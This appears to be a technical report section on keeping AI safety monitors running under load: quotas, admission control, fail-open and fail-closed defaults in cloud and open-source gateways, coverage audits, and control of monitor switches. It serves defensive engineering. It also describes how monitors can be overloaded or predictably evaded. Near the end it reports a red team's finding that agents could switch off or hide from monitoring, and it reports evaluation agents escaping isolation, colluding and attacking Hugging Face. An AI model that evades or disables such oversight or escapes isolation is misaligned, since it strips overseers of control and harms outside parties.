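Strict priority can starve users if monitors need the entire pool. Weighted fair sharing prevents this by giving each class of work a minimum share of capacity:

share_i = w_i / Σ w_j

Here w_i is the weight of class i, and the sum covers all classes with work waiting. With a weight of 1 for monitors and 4 for users, monitors get at least 20% of the pool whenever they need it. Users can take whatever the monitors leave, so almost no capacity is wasted. However, the guaranteed share doesn't grow with demand. If monitors normally need 10% of a full pool and an attack triples that to 30%, they receive 20% and fall behind.

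llm-d offers a simpler form called round-robin, which gives each customer in a priority band a turn. The turns count requests, so a 100,000-token transcript and a 500-token chat both use one. Google found that counting requests is often a poor way to measure capacity, because requests differ so much, and prefers to measure the processor time they use. For a weighted share to mean much on a language model, the scheduler would similarly have to count tokens or GPU-seconds.

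Quotas limit how much each customer can use. In Google's example, a service has 10,000 processors, but the quotas of its four largest customers add up to 13,000. Setting quotas above total capacity wastes less than reserving processors separately for each customer, and it works as long as the customers don't all reach their limits together. Such quotas can stop one customer from overloading the service for everyone else, but they can't guarantee capacity during a general surge.

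The operator should set a quota for second-stage monitoring compute as well as for requests. A customer can triple the load on the second stage without sending more requests if a larger share of its requests is suspicious.

### Planning around Model Armor's quota

Some operators use a monitor hosted by a cloud provider, such as Google Cloud's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for problems such as prompt injection and harmful content. By default, Google Cloud allows 1,200 calls a minute for each project, its unit for grouping a customer's resources. Checking both the prompt and the response takes two calls, so the quota covers 600 interactions a minute, or ten a second. According to Google Cloud's list of limits, all applications in a project share this quota.

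In Google Cloud's planning example, an application with 500 users a minute needs 1,000 calls a minute. Google Cloud recommends adding 20% to 30% for unexpected peaks, for a total of 1,200 to 1,300. The default quota of 1,200 therefore covers only the smallest recommended buffer, and operators of larger applications have to request more.

A buffer of 20% is far too small for a surge that triples traffic. The 1,500 interactions a minute would need 3,000 calls, and Model Armor would reject 1,800 of them with an error. If the rejections are random and the application continues without a verdict, only 240 interactions (16%) get both checks, while 720 get one and 540 get none. If the application accepted only 600 interactions a minute, the same quota would cover both checks for all of them.

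Agents use up the quota much faster than chats. If screening each action takes one call and screening its result takes another, an agent that takes six actions a minute uses 12 calls a minute. The default quota would support 100 such agents. Model Armor's integration with Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for workplace agents, uses fewer calls because it screens only the user's first prompt and the final response, which leaves the intermediate steps unchecked.

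A successful call doesn't always produce a verdict. Model Armor's filter for prompt injection handles up to 10,000 tokens. If a longer text doesn't trigger a match, the filter reports that the check was skipped, not that it found nothing. Checking a 100,000-token transcript in parts would take at least ten calls. Model Armor's real-time streaming mode has no token limit, so it may be a better choice for long sessions.

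Integrations with other Google Cloud services can hit a separate limit of 600 requests a minute to a component called ExternalProcessor. Google Cloud's quota list doesn't include how many of these requests one interaction uses, so an operator would have to measure this before relying on the larger figure.

### Joint admission

The Model Armor example shows the benefit of accepting only as many requests as the operator can check. Joint admission applies this rule to every request. The system accepts a request only if it can reserve capacity for both the answer and the checks, so an overload reduces service before it reduces coverage. A simple version works as follows:

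1. Estimate the compute for the answer, the first-stage check and the second-stage check. Multiply the last of these by the current escalation rate for similar traffic.
2. Check in a single operation whether the model and all the monitors have enough free capacity.
3. If they do, reserve all of it and start the request. If any part is missing, reserve nothing and keep the request in the queue until its deadline, then reject it.
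4. Release the second-stage reservation if the first stage clears the exchange. Otherwise, keep it until the verdict arrives.
5. Recalculate the escalation rate every few seconds, and admit fewer requests when it rises.

Reserving everything in one operation prevents a deadlock in which answers occupy the memory needed to check them. Multiplying by the escalation rate avoids waste, because reserving a full second-stage slot for each of 10,000 exchanges would require about 18 times the capacity that the system normally uses. If exchanges escalate independently, the number of escalations in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 23, so a shared reserve of 620 slots would nearly always be enough.

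During an attack, escalations are not independent, so the system has to keep recalculating their rate. If it takes five seconds to detect that the rate has tripled, about 4,300 exchanges build up in the queue. The resulting wait is five or six seconds, compared with 65 seconds without joint admission.

With an escalation rate of 16.5% and a second stage that handles 790 exchanges a second, the system can accept only about 4,790 of the 10,000 requests that arrive each second. It would reject more than half of all requests because of a surge that only some users caused. Attackers could deliberately cause such a surge to deny service to others.

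Estimating escalation rates separately for different customers reduces the damage. Suppose one group sends 2,000 of 10,000 requests and 60.5% of them escalate, while the other 8,000 escalate at the usual 5.5%. The system can accept all 8,000 ordinary requests and use the remaining 350 slots for the other group.

| Rule | Requests rejected or stopped per second | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Joint admission with one escalation rate | 5,212 | 52% |
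| Joint admission with a separate rate for each group | 1,422 | 14% |
| Accept every request, stop escalated ones without a slot | 860 | 8.6% |

Under all three rules, every escalated exchange that continues gets checked. The last rule affects the fewest users because it waits until the probe has identified the exchanges that need a slot. But it wastes the compute already spent on the answers it interrupts, and users may see an answer stop halfway. Most of the interrupted exchanges would be harmless, since most escalated exchanges are.

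For short chats, the last rule is probably the best choice. Joint admission is better for agents, because stopping an agent halfway can leave files half edited or a payment made without the matching order. It also rejects fewer sessions unnecessarily when a monitor checks every session. If the reviewing model can handle 1,000 sessions and 1,200 arrive, joint admission rejects 200, the same number that would otherwise go unreviewed.

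llm-d's flow control decides whether to release a request from the saturation of the pool that will serve it. An operator who wants joint admission would therefore have to add the monitors' capacity to that decision, for example in the gateway that receives requests.

### Service targets for a monitor

A service target lets operators measure these guarantees. For a monitor, it should specify coverage, lag and availability, each over a period short enough that averaging doesn't hide brief failures.

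An operator with steady traffic could meet a coverage target of 99.9% over 30 days while checking nothing for 43 minutes. A second target of, say, 99% in every minute would rule this out. The operator should set both targets for each route and customer group, and count only completed verdicts, not calls that Model Armor skipped or rejected.

A daily target can also hide long lags. In the queue example, about 184,000 escalated exchanges would wait more than ten seconds because of the one-minute surge. If this happened once a day, they would make up only 0.4% of the day's 47.6 million escalated exchanges. The operator would meet a target of starting 99% of each day's checks within ten seconds, even though some took over a minute to start. A better target combines a percentile for each minute with a maximum lag, which the operator can base on how soon an agent could do something irreversible.

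Availability is the share of time in which the monitor can return a valid verdict before its deadline. The operator can measure it by sending regular test exchanges, even when there is little real traffic. If an in-line monitor must approve every answer, its failures also reduce the availability of the whole service. If the model and monitor are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available about 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime over 30 days rises from 43 minutes for the model alone to 86 minutes for the service.

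Tests of these targets have to include overload. NVIDIA points out that priority has no visible effect unless requests are waiting, so a test at normal load proves very little. Red Hat Developer recommends saturating the shared pool with a realistic mix of traffic, watching both the central queue and the servers, and repeating the test with different ceilings. To test monitoring, the operator should also raise the escalation rate, then time how long the backlog takes to clear afterwards. In the queue example, it should take about 215 seconds, and a much longer time would mean that the classifiers handle fewer exchanges than the operator assumed.

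## What happens when a monitor is late, overloaded or down

Reserved capacity and joint admission make a monitor less likely to fall behind, but it can still crash, lose its network connection or run out of time. The serving system then has an answer or action without a verdict and needs a rule for handling it. The simplest rules are to let it through (failing open) or block it (failing closed), and there are several less drastic ones.

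| Response | Effect on users | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchecked (fail open) | None that they would notice | The monitor stops nothing until it recovers |
| Refuse (fail closed) | Every request that needs the check fails | Nothing goes out unchecked, but refusals can themselves cause harm |
| Wait | A delay, up to some deadline | No change before the deadline, when another rule has to take over |
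| Use a cheaper monitor | Little delay, perhaps more mistaken refusals | The fallback misses more attacks |
| Restrict the model's tools | Conversation continues, but some tasks stop | The agent can't do damage through those tools but can still write harmful text |
| Hold only irreversible actions | Agents work until they reach such an action | Unchecked damage is mostly limited to what the operator can undo |

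Waiting is a sensible first step because many failures last only a second or two. Once the model has finished an answer, the engine can free its KV cache and keep only the text, so a waiting answer takes very little memory. Retrying failed checks is riskier, because if a gateway sends each one three more times, an overloaded monitor can receive four times its normal load. AWS's *Quotas*, which covers safety checks on Amazon's Bedrock platform, recommends exponential backoff, in which each retry waits longer than the one before. AWS may also reject a sudden burst of checks from a customer who is below the default limit of 1,500 a minute.

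A cascade already contains a monitor that needs less compute, the first-stage probe, which can take over if the second-stage classifier fails. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example fails while the system serves 10,000 exchanges a second. Failing closed would refuse the 550 that the probe escalates each second, although at Anthropic's measured rates the full system would have refused only about five of them. Failing open would release all 550, including every attack that the system would otherwise have stopped. The operator could instead let the probe decide alone and refuse only the 100 with the highest scores each second. How many attacks this catches depends on how well the probe ranks exchanges, so the operator has to test that threshold before an outage. The fallback also has to keep working through whatever broke the main monitor, which a second classifier on the same servers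 probably wouldn't.

A chat service without tools can instead switch to a smaller model that lacks the knowledge to give dangerous help. Users get worse answers for a while, but the service stays up.

### What Google and Microsoft do when a check fails

Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which runs Google's models for businesses, mostly fails open. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, if Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or isn't available in the region, the platform skips it and continues with the request. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses.

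In the mode that blocks violations, the platform still reports permission and quota errors, so a customer who exceeds its own quota should find out. An overload of Model Armor itself, however, can silently remove the check. A request also fails if it names a template (a saved set of filter settings) that doesn't exist in the region, although it goes through if the Model Armor service itself is missing.

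Model Armor has the opposite default when a Google Cloud load balancer calls it. Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service* says that a failed check ends the request with a general server error, or resets the connection if the answer has already begun. Google Cloud recommends this setting to operators who put security first. But both of its sample configuration files for Model Armor set it to fail open, so an operator who copies them loses the stricter default. The sample in *Configure an authorization extension*, which covers access permissions, leaves failing open off.

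The timeout matters as much as the failure setting. Operators can set it anywhere from 10 milliseconds to one second. A Model Armor check takes about 250 milliseconds, so if the timeout is 200 milliseconds and the system is set to fail open, most requests could pass unchecked even though nothing is broken.

The content filter for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on Azure also fails open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, says that a request still completes, without filtering, if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response has the normal success code, 200. The only sign of a problem is an error in the `content_filter_results` field, which Microsoft recommends that applications check for.

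An application can easily miss this error. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same rule but put the error in a field called content_filter_result, without the final "s". *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a January 2024 response with both fields, in which the plural one is empty and the singular one contains the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that read only the plural field would have missed the error. The answer was also empty, although the service counted 1,192 output tokens, so the thread is weak evidence that harmful text got through.

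### Text that users see before the check ends

Even a working filter can let harmful text out if it runs asynchronously. By default, Microsoft's service collects a chunk of the answer, checks it and then releases it, so text arrives in bursts. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, which releases every token immediately while it checks the text. Microsoft guarantees that this filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream then stops.

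In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The verdict that stops the answer covers characters 65 to 1,056, so the user may already have received 991 characters, or about 170 words. Microsoft advises applications to remove such text from the screen. This works for a swear word in a writing tool, but not if the recipient has saved the text. It also doesn't protect against a customer who misuses the service, since that customer controls the application that is supposed to remove the text.

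Microsoft recommends buffering for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for internal developer tools and creative writing. The Asynchronous Filter was a preview for approved customers in October 2024 and was available to all customers by April 2026.

The Asynchronous Filter also reports how far it has fully checked the text. An agent application can therefore show ordinary text as it arrives but wait to execute a tool call until the filter has checked past the end of that call.

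AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. By default, the guardrail buffers and scans chunks before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem, but it can't mask sensitive information. AWS states no limit like Microsoft's 1,000 characters, and its description of the two modes doesn't cover what happens if the guardrail fails. The software that calls the guardrail can set its own rule for failures. MuleSoft's gateway, which can send prompts and responses to Bedrock Guardrails, rejects the request by default if the check fails or takes longer than five seconds, but the operator can set it to fail open instead.

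### Defaults in open-source software

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to many models. Its *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode that checks the prompt while the model works and holds the response until the check finishes. If the check takes 250 milliseconds and the model takes two seconds, the check doesn't delay the full response.

LiteLLM's default response when a safety check fails depends on the check. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, the gateway returns an error if it can't reach Vigil Guard. If Cygnal fails, the gateway lets the request through and logs the failure, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*. An operator who replaces Vigil Guard with Cygnal therefore switches from failing closed to failing open unless they also change the default setting.

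A single check can have both defaults. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, has an integration with LiteLLM that blocks a request if the gateway can't reach Fiddler's server, but lets it through if a check inside that server times out. An overload could easily cause such a timeout. NeuralTrust's setting for failing open covers every unsuccessful reply, including the one for exceeding a rate limit. With that setting on, a surge in a customer's traffic could use up the quota and let requests through unchecked. Google's platform still reports an error in that case.

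Software also has to recognise when a check has failed. Cygnal should return a score from 0 to 1, and LiteLLM treats anything else as a failed check. This includes "not a number", the value computers produce for an undefined calculation. Any test of whether this value exceeds a threshold is false, so a gateway without this rule would treat the broken score as a pass.

When a check fails to run, OpenAI's open-source Guardrails library lets the application continue by default and reports no violation, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. This makes a failure harder to tell from a pass. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", although engineers often use that term for equipment that stops in a safe state. A stricter setting raises an error instead. Mend's similar library also lets the application continue by default, but it marks the result as a failed execution. The application can then apply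 its own rule, for example by delaying a payment but not a chat reply.

### The precedent of audit logs

Security engineers faced a similar choice with audit logs, the records of who did what on a computer. Control AU-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers failures of audit logging. It requires an organisation to alert the responsible people within a set time and take further actions it chose in advance, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting down the system.

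One optional addition to AU-5 calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode when logging fails, unless the organisation has another way to log. Another rejects or delays network traffic above a threshold set by the log's storage capacity, which resembles joint admission. NIST's standard sets of controls include neither, even for systems where a failure would do the most damage.

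Linux and Windows can both be set to stop a machine when logging fails. An administrator can configure Linux's audit service to ignore a full disk, suspend logging or halt the machine. Windows has a setting that shuts down the computer when it can't write to the security log, after which only administrators can log on until one of them resets the setting. Shutting down suits a machine whose owner would rather lose the service than the log records, but it also means anyone who can generate enough log entries may be able to stop the machine.

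The precedent supports alerting people and choosing a rule in advance more than it supports always halting. A missing audit record makes damage harder to investigate, whereas a missing in-line check can let the damage happen. An asynchronous reviewer is closer to an audit log because it can catch up later if the operator has kept the text. If the durable log of an agent's tool calls fails, a second log on another system lets work continue. Without a second log, the operator could allow reads but hold every action that changes something, because neither a person nor a reviewing model could reliably reconstruct those actions later.

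### Weighing a refusal against a missed attack

The main argument for failing open is availability, because if an in-line monitor fails closed, the service stops whenever the monitor does. The great majority of the requests refused during that time will be harmless, and some will be urgent, such as a nurse's question about a drug dose.

The argument for failing closed is that attackers can exploit an outage. If a monitor fails open, an attacker who can overload it can then send whatever it would have stopped.

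A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, D the share of those that a working monitor would stop, H the average harm from one of them and R the cost of refusing a harmless request. For each request, failing open costs q · D · H on average, and failing closed costs (1 − q) · R. Failing closed is therefore better when

H > R · (1 − q) / (q · D)

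Suppose a mistaken refusal costs 10 cents, the monitor stops 90% of harmful requests and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Failing closed is then worthwhile if a harmful request does more than about $1,100 of damage on average. If attackers cause the outage or learn about it, and 1 request in 100 becomes harmful, the threshold falls to about $11. An operator who sets the threshold from ordinary traffic could therefore set it about 100 times too high for such an outage.

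Whether to fail open or closed also depends on the type of harm. An offensive joke does little damage, and the operator can apologise for it, so failing open for a few minutes is reasonable. Detailed help with a biological weapon could do enormous damage, and very few legitimate users need such an answer immediately. The operator should fail closed in this case, but can refuse only the exchanges that the first stage escalates. Leaked personal data falls in between. The operator can't recall it, but a short wait is usually a minor inconvenience for the user.

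In conversations about self-harm, refusing to answer may cut off a user who needs help, and an unchecked answer may make things worse for that same user. A prepared message with a crisis line number is better than an error page and doesn't need a monitor.

These differences are a good reason to set the failure rule separately for each harm and each monitor, since a single rule for the whole service would treat the joke and weapon cases the same way.

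### Holding irreversible actions

For agents, the operator can also base the response on whether an action can be undone. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, allows only low-risk, read-only actions to continue in some kinds of failure. penserai, another small project, denies an agent's action by default if the reviewing model times out or returns an error. agentgateway lets operators choose a failure mode for each check on tool calls, so a calendar lookup and a bank transfer could follow different rules. These projects document what the software should do, but offer little evidence of how well the rules work during a real outage.

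Holding only irreversible actions interrupts far fewer agents than failing closed. Suppose an agent takes six actions a minute, and 1 in 50 is irreversible. If these actions occur at random, about 78% of agents get through a two-minute outage without reaching one. In a ten-minute outage, about 70% reach at least one and have to wait. With 1,000 agents, failing open for those ten minutes would let about 1,200 irreversible actions through unchecked.

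The operator has to classify actions as reversible or irreversible before an outage. Reading a file is usually harmless, and the operator can undo an edit if it has a saved copy. It can't undo an email, a published post or the deletion of the only backup. A command-line tool is difficult to classify because it can do all of these. One solution is to treat it as irreversible unless it runs in a sandbox with a snapshot and no network access. Unclassified tools should count as irreversible too. Even a web search sends data to an outside server, so read-only actions aren't always safe.

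The damage from reversible actions can also build up. An agent that edits 500 files during an outage leaves a lot to restore, so the operator should limit how many actions the agent can take unchecked or how long it can run unchecked. When the monitor recovers, it should review all the unchecked steps before it releases the held action, because it may need them to understand that action.

An agent can often do other work while an action waits for the monitor. When a check finds a violation in a tool call, OpenAI's Guardrails library by default rejects only that call and lets the agent explain the problem to the user. A system could likewise hold only the affected action and let the agent continue, but the agent shouldn't learn that the monitor is down. OpenAI's tests on Astra showed that a model may behave differently when it knows about a monitor. A neutral message that the action is pending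 is safer.

All of this requires a check at the tool call. Microsoft's Foundry platform can screen an agent's tool calls and the results they return, though both features are still in preview. If an agent has its own guardrail, that guardrail fully replaces the underlying model's. An agent whose guardrail covers only the user's input and the final answer therefore gets no screening of its tool calls, and a failure rule has no effect where the operator never set up a check.

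### False alarms and predictable gaps

Failing closed stops attackers from bypassing the monitor, but it lets anyone who can overload the monitor take down the service. False alarms create a similar weakness, because anyone who can influence what a monitor reads has some influence over how often it raises an alarm. False alarms can deny service to others if each alarm pauses work, or delay the response to real alarms if a person has to review them all.

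Suppose 20 reviewers spend five minutes on each alert, so they can handle 240 an hour, and they normally receive 200. If 2,000 false alerts also arrive in one hour and the reviewers choose at random, they reach only 11% of the usual 200. The operator might respond by raising the threshold or switching the monitor off, which leaves everyone with less protection. Giving each customer a separate queue and pausing only the session that triggered the alert both limit the damage. Each pause should also have a time limit, after which a second monitor or a senior reviewer decides whether to lift it.

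When a monitor can't check everything, the operator must choose what to skip. A predictable rule, such as skipping the longest requests, is weak because attackers can discover it and craft requests that won't be checked. DMI-Lib's option of dropping the newest requests has this problem too.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the attacks it reads but can read only half of the traffic. If a predictable rule decides which half it reads, an attacker who knows the rule can avoid detection entirely. If the monitor samples at random, each attempt has a 45% chance of detection, and the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 99.7%.

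Each attempt still has a 55% chance of success, so the operator shouldn't rely on sampling for harms that take only one successful attempt. Sampling helps most when one detection leads to closer checks on everything else from that account.

The choice of what to check must also be hard to predict. If the system always samples the same accounts, attackers can find an account that it never checks. A new random draw for each session avoids this. For agents, the system should draw whole sessions so the reviewer sees connected steps together. The operator can sample risky traffic more heavily, as long as every kind of traffic has some chance of being checked.

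### A decision table for a chat service and an agent

The table applies these rules to two invented services, a chat service and an agent. The chat service has a probe on every exchange and a classifier for escalated ones. The agent can edit files, send emails and make payments. It has an in-line check on tool calls, an asynchronous reviewer and a durable log. The time limits are examples. The system also alerts the person on duty whenever a problem lasts more than a few seconds.

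| Situation | Chat service | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| In-line check is less than two seconds late | Hold the unchecked part of the answer | Hold the action |
| In-line check is down for several minutes | Release what the probe clears. Refuse escalated exchanges about weapons, and let the probe decide on the rest with a threshold set in advance | Allow reads and a limited number of edits with saved copies. Hold emails, payments and permanent deletions |
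| In-line check can handle only half of its normal load | Check all escalated exchanges about weapons first, then a random sample of the others | Start fewer new sessions, and check irreversible actions before anything else |
| Probe stops working | Move traffic to servers where it works. If there are none, switch to a smaller model without dangerous knowledge | Not applicable |
| Asynchronous reviewer falls behind | Not applicable | Continue while the lag is under ten minutes. After that, hold irreversible actions until the reviewer catches up |
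| Durable log is unavailable | Keep records in a local buffer, and stop accepting new requests before it fills | Use the second log. If that fails too, allow only reads |
| Alarms suddenly increase tenfold | Limit the customers who cause the increase, and send reviewers a random sample of those customers' alerts | Pause only the sessions that raised alarms, with a time limit on each pause |

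## Checking that every request and action was monitored

A monitor that raises no alerts may have checked everything and found nothing, or it may never have run. Alerts are usually too rare for their absence to show which. Anthropic's production system would refuse about 0.05% of exchanges, which on a route with 1,000 exchanges an hour is one every two hours on average. Most hours would therefore have no refusals, and an operator would need to see about six such hours in a row before having good reason to suspect a fault.

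A partial failure is much harder to notice. If the monitor skips 1% of exchanges, the refusal rate falls from 0.05% to 0.0495%. Distinguishing that drop from random variation takes roughly 40,000 refusals, or 80 million exchanges, even if the rate of attacks stays constant. Error messages may not reveal the failure either, because some cloud filters return a normal response when they skip a check. The operator therefore needs positive evidence that each check took place.

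### A signed verdict for each request

The monitor can provide evidence that it checked every request by issuing a verdict for each one, including the harmless ones. A useful verdict contains the request's identifier, the score, the monitor's version, the range of tokens the monitor read and a hash of the text (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text). The monitor signs the verdict with a private key that no other program holds. Any program with the matching public key can then confirm that the verdict came from the monitor and has not been altered.

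For an in-line check, the gateway that sends answers to users verifies the signature and holds any answer that lacks a valid one. For an asynchronous check, a separate program looks for the verdict once the permitted lag has passed.

Without the hash, a faulty program could attach the verdict on one text to another. Without the token range, a monitor that read the first 10,000 tokens of a 100,000-token transcript would appear to have read all of it. In a cascade, the operator must also check for a second verdict whenever the first score exceeds the threshold.

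A signature in the common Ed25519 scheme is 64 bytes, about 1.6% of the space taken up by the tokens in a 1,000-token exchange. A valid signature shows only that a program with the key issued the verdict. A broken classifier that calls every text harmless can still sign its verdicts.

### Matching requests to verdicts

The operator can then calculate

coverage = served requests with a valid, completed verdict / all served requests

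A coverage audit should match the identifiers of requests and verdicts, because their totals can agree by accident. Suppose a system serves 1,000 requests, skips the safety check on 20 and checks another 20 twice after a retry. It logs 1,000 verdicts, but only 980 requests were checked, so coverage is 98%.

The list of served requests has to come from a system other than the monitor. Billing records are a good source for customer traffic, since the company has a reason to keep them complete, but they often leave out employees' use. The serving engines' token counts are a useful second source. If the engines generated 50 billion tokens in a day and the monitor's verdicts cover 48.5 billion, the missing 3% may come from a route that nobody included in either the request list or the monitor's coverage.

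Sequence numbers reveal gaps without a second list to compare against. The gateway numbers the requests in each session before passing them on, so if the monitor returns verdicts for 41, 42 and 44, the verdict for 43 is missing. The gateway has to assign the numbers because the monitor would number only the requests it received, leaving no gap. A missing last request also leaves no gap, so the gateway has to record the final number when the session ends and send its current number at regular intervals in case the session crashes.

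An attacker or an agent with access to the records could also delete some and renumber the rest. Including a hash of the previous record in each new one makes such changes detectable, as long as the latest hash is stored somewhere neither can reach. Write-once storage gives similar protection by preventing later edits.

### Test cases with known answers

The operator can test the classifier behind the signatures by sending it harmless texts with known answers. Antivirus programs have long been tested this way with the EICAR file, a harmless piece of text that they report as malware by agreement. A language model operator could train its monitor to flag an invented phrase, then send that phrase through the same route as customers' requests. It should also send ordinary texts that the monitor ought to clear, in case it has started to flag everything.

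If a test produces no verdict, coverage is missing. A low score means the monitor processed the text but failed to detect the problem. An invented phrase is enough to test coverage, but testing detection requires realistic examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, because a monitor can detect the phrase every time and still miss most real attacks.

If the monitor silently skips a fraction q of checks, the probability that n independent tests reveal it is

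P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If a monitor skips a fraction q = 1% of requests and actions, 300 tests have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of catching at least one skip. When q is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/q tests, or about 3,000 for a monitor that skips 0.1%. Running 300 tests takes five minutes at one test per second and 25 hours at one test every five minutes.

The formula assumes that each test is as likely to be skipped as a real request, which is false if the monitor skips checks only at peaks. Suppose one busy hour carries a fifth of the day's traffic, and the monitor skips 5% of checks in that hour and none in the rest of the day, so that it skips 1% overall, as before. Tests that run only at night would never find the fault. If the operator spreads 300 tests evenly over 24 hours, only 12 or 13 fall in the busy hour, and the chance of finding the fault is about 47%. If the tests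 follow traffic, 60 fall in that hour and the chance is 95%.

A simple way to keep tests in proportion to traffic is to send one after every 100,000 real requests. The tests also need to match real traffic in length, language and route. A short test phrase can't reveal that a filter skips long documents. And if the tests always come from the same account, someone may exempt that account from rate limits, so the tests pass while checks on customers' requests fail.

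### Disabling a monitor on purpose

In a fault test, the operator disables a monitor during a realistic load test and checks whether anyone receives an alert, the failure rule takes effect and the coverage figure falls by the right amount. If a route fails open and serves 100 requests a second, stopping its monitor for 60 seconds should leave 6,000 requests without a verdict. If the coverage record lists only 5,200, the count of served requests has missed 800.

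Testing how the system handles a monitor failure is safer with replayed harmless traffic than with live traffic, because an attacker could exploit the gap in monitoring. The operator should also test faults other than a crash, such as a slow monitor, an expired signing key or a classifier that always returns the same score. Each method of checking coverage misses some of these faults.

| Fault | Found by matching verdicts? | Found by sequence numbers? | Found by test cases? |
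|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor crashes and requests go through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor calls everything harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor skips checks only at peaks | Yes | Yes | Only if tests follow traffic |
| Monitor reads only the start of long texts | Only if verdicts give the token range | No | Only with long tests |
| A route has no monitor | Only if the served list includes the route | Only if the gateway numbers its requests | Only if tests use the route |

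### Paths that monitoring tends to miss

The last row of the table is the most difficult, because the operator has to know that a route exists before testing it. Streaming is easy to overlook. If a user disconnects halfway through an answer, a check that waits for the complete answer may never start, even though the user already has half the text. Similarly, if an agent's reviewer runs at the end of each turn and the session crashes mid-turn, that turn may never be reviewed. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is moving towards reviewing its training runs and internal Codex traffic at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long a turn can go unreviewed.

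Batch endpoints accept thousands of requests at once and often use separate queueing software, so a monitor attached to the chat gateway may miss them. Employees may also bypass the gateway by calling the serving engine directly. Evaluations and training runs often use research code that never passes through the gateway, and engineers sometimes deliberately turn off safeguards for these runs. When another company's cloud hosts the model, the developer may receive neither the text nor a count of requests, and would need a contract requiring the host to report monitoring coverage.

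Outside evaluators found that monitoring coverage at OpenAI differed between routes. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent three weeks there from 21 July 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise, which focused on how much of the company's internal agent traffic was monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the Responses API internally, with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Codex is a single product, so it is probably easier to connect to a monitor than the many programs that employees write around an API.

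"Eligible" is weaker than "monitored", since the monitor can still crash or fall behind on eligible traffic. The Codex figure also leaves 0.8% outside, compared with the less than 0.1% that OpenAI had given for its internal coding agents. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, which is why a coverage figure needs a stated denominator. Matching identifiers would have given one number rather than a range of 75–94%, so OpenAI may not have had such a count for this traffic in July.

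### Who may switch a monitor off

Someone has to be able to switch a monitor off, because a faulty classifier can block thousands of harmless requests. But the caller should not be able to do this. If an option in the request disables the monitor, attackers will use it, and honest developers may copy it from a sample configuration without noticing.

The monitored agent should not be able to switch off monitoring, which is harder to ensure because coding agents often run with the permissions of the employee who started them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* describes two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents and an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor. The evaluators also found a way in which Codex agents could, in principle, take any action available to their user, including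 switching off monitoring if the user could do so.

The setting therefore belongs in a separate system that neither the agent's account nor its user's account can change. The signing key needs the same protection, or an agent could issue its own verdicts. A sensible rule would require approval from two people, at least one of them outside the team that wants the monitor off. The serving team has a reason to disable monitors under load, as does a research team during an experiment. Each approval should cover a named workload and expire automatically, so that a one-hour exception doesn't last for months.

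Operators also need to be able to turn off blocking without turning off monitoring. OpenAI measures a model's maximum cyberattack ability without the classifiers that normally block its attempts, since blocking would make the model look less capable than it is. The company could leave on an asynchronous reviewer that only alerts staff during these tests, because it wouldn't block anything.

### The Hugging Face incident

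In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

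OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that the company uses in production. The company's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on employees' coding agents, not research workloads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) differs slightly, listing frontier reinforcement learning runs among the workloads the monitoring had focused on. In both accounts, the monitoring did not cover some tool-using work, including the July evaluations.

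The research environment did have conventional security monitoring, which raised alerts before the attack.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance of the messages was still not apparent to incident-response leaders in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that the run didn't need to stop |
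| 5 July | Monitoring flagged an outage in a shared service | OpenAI found that agents had compromised the service, took it offline later that day, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

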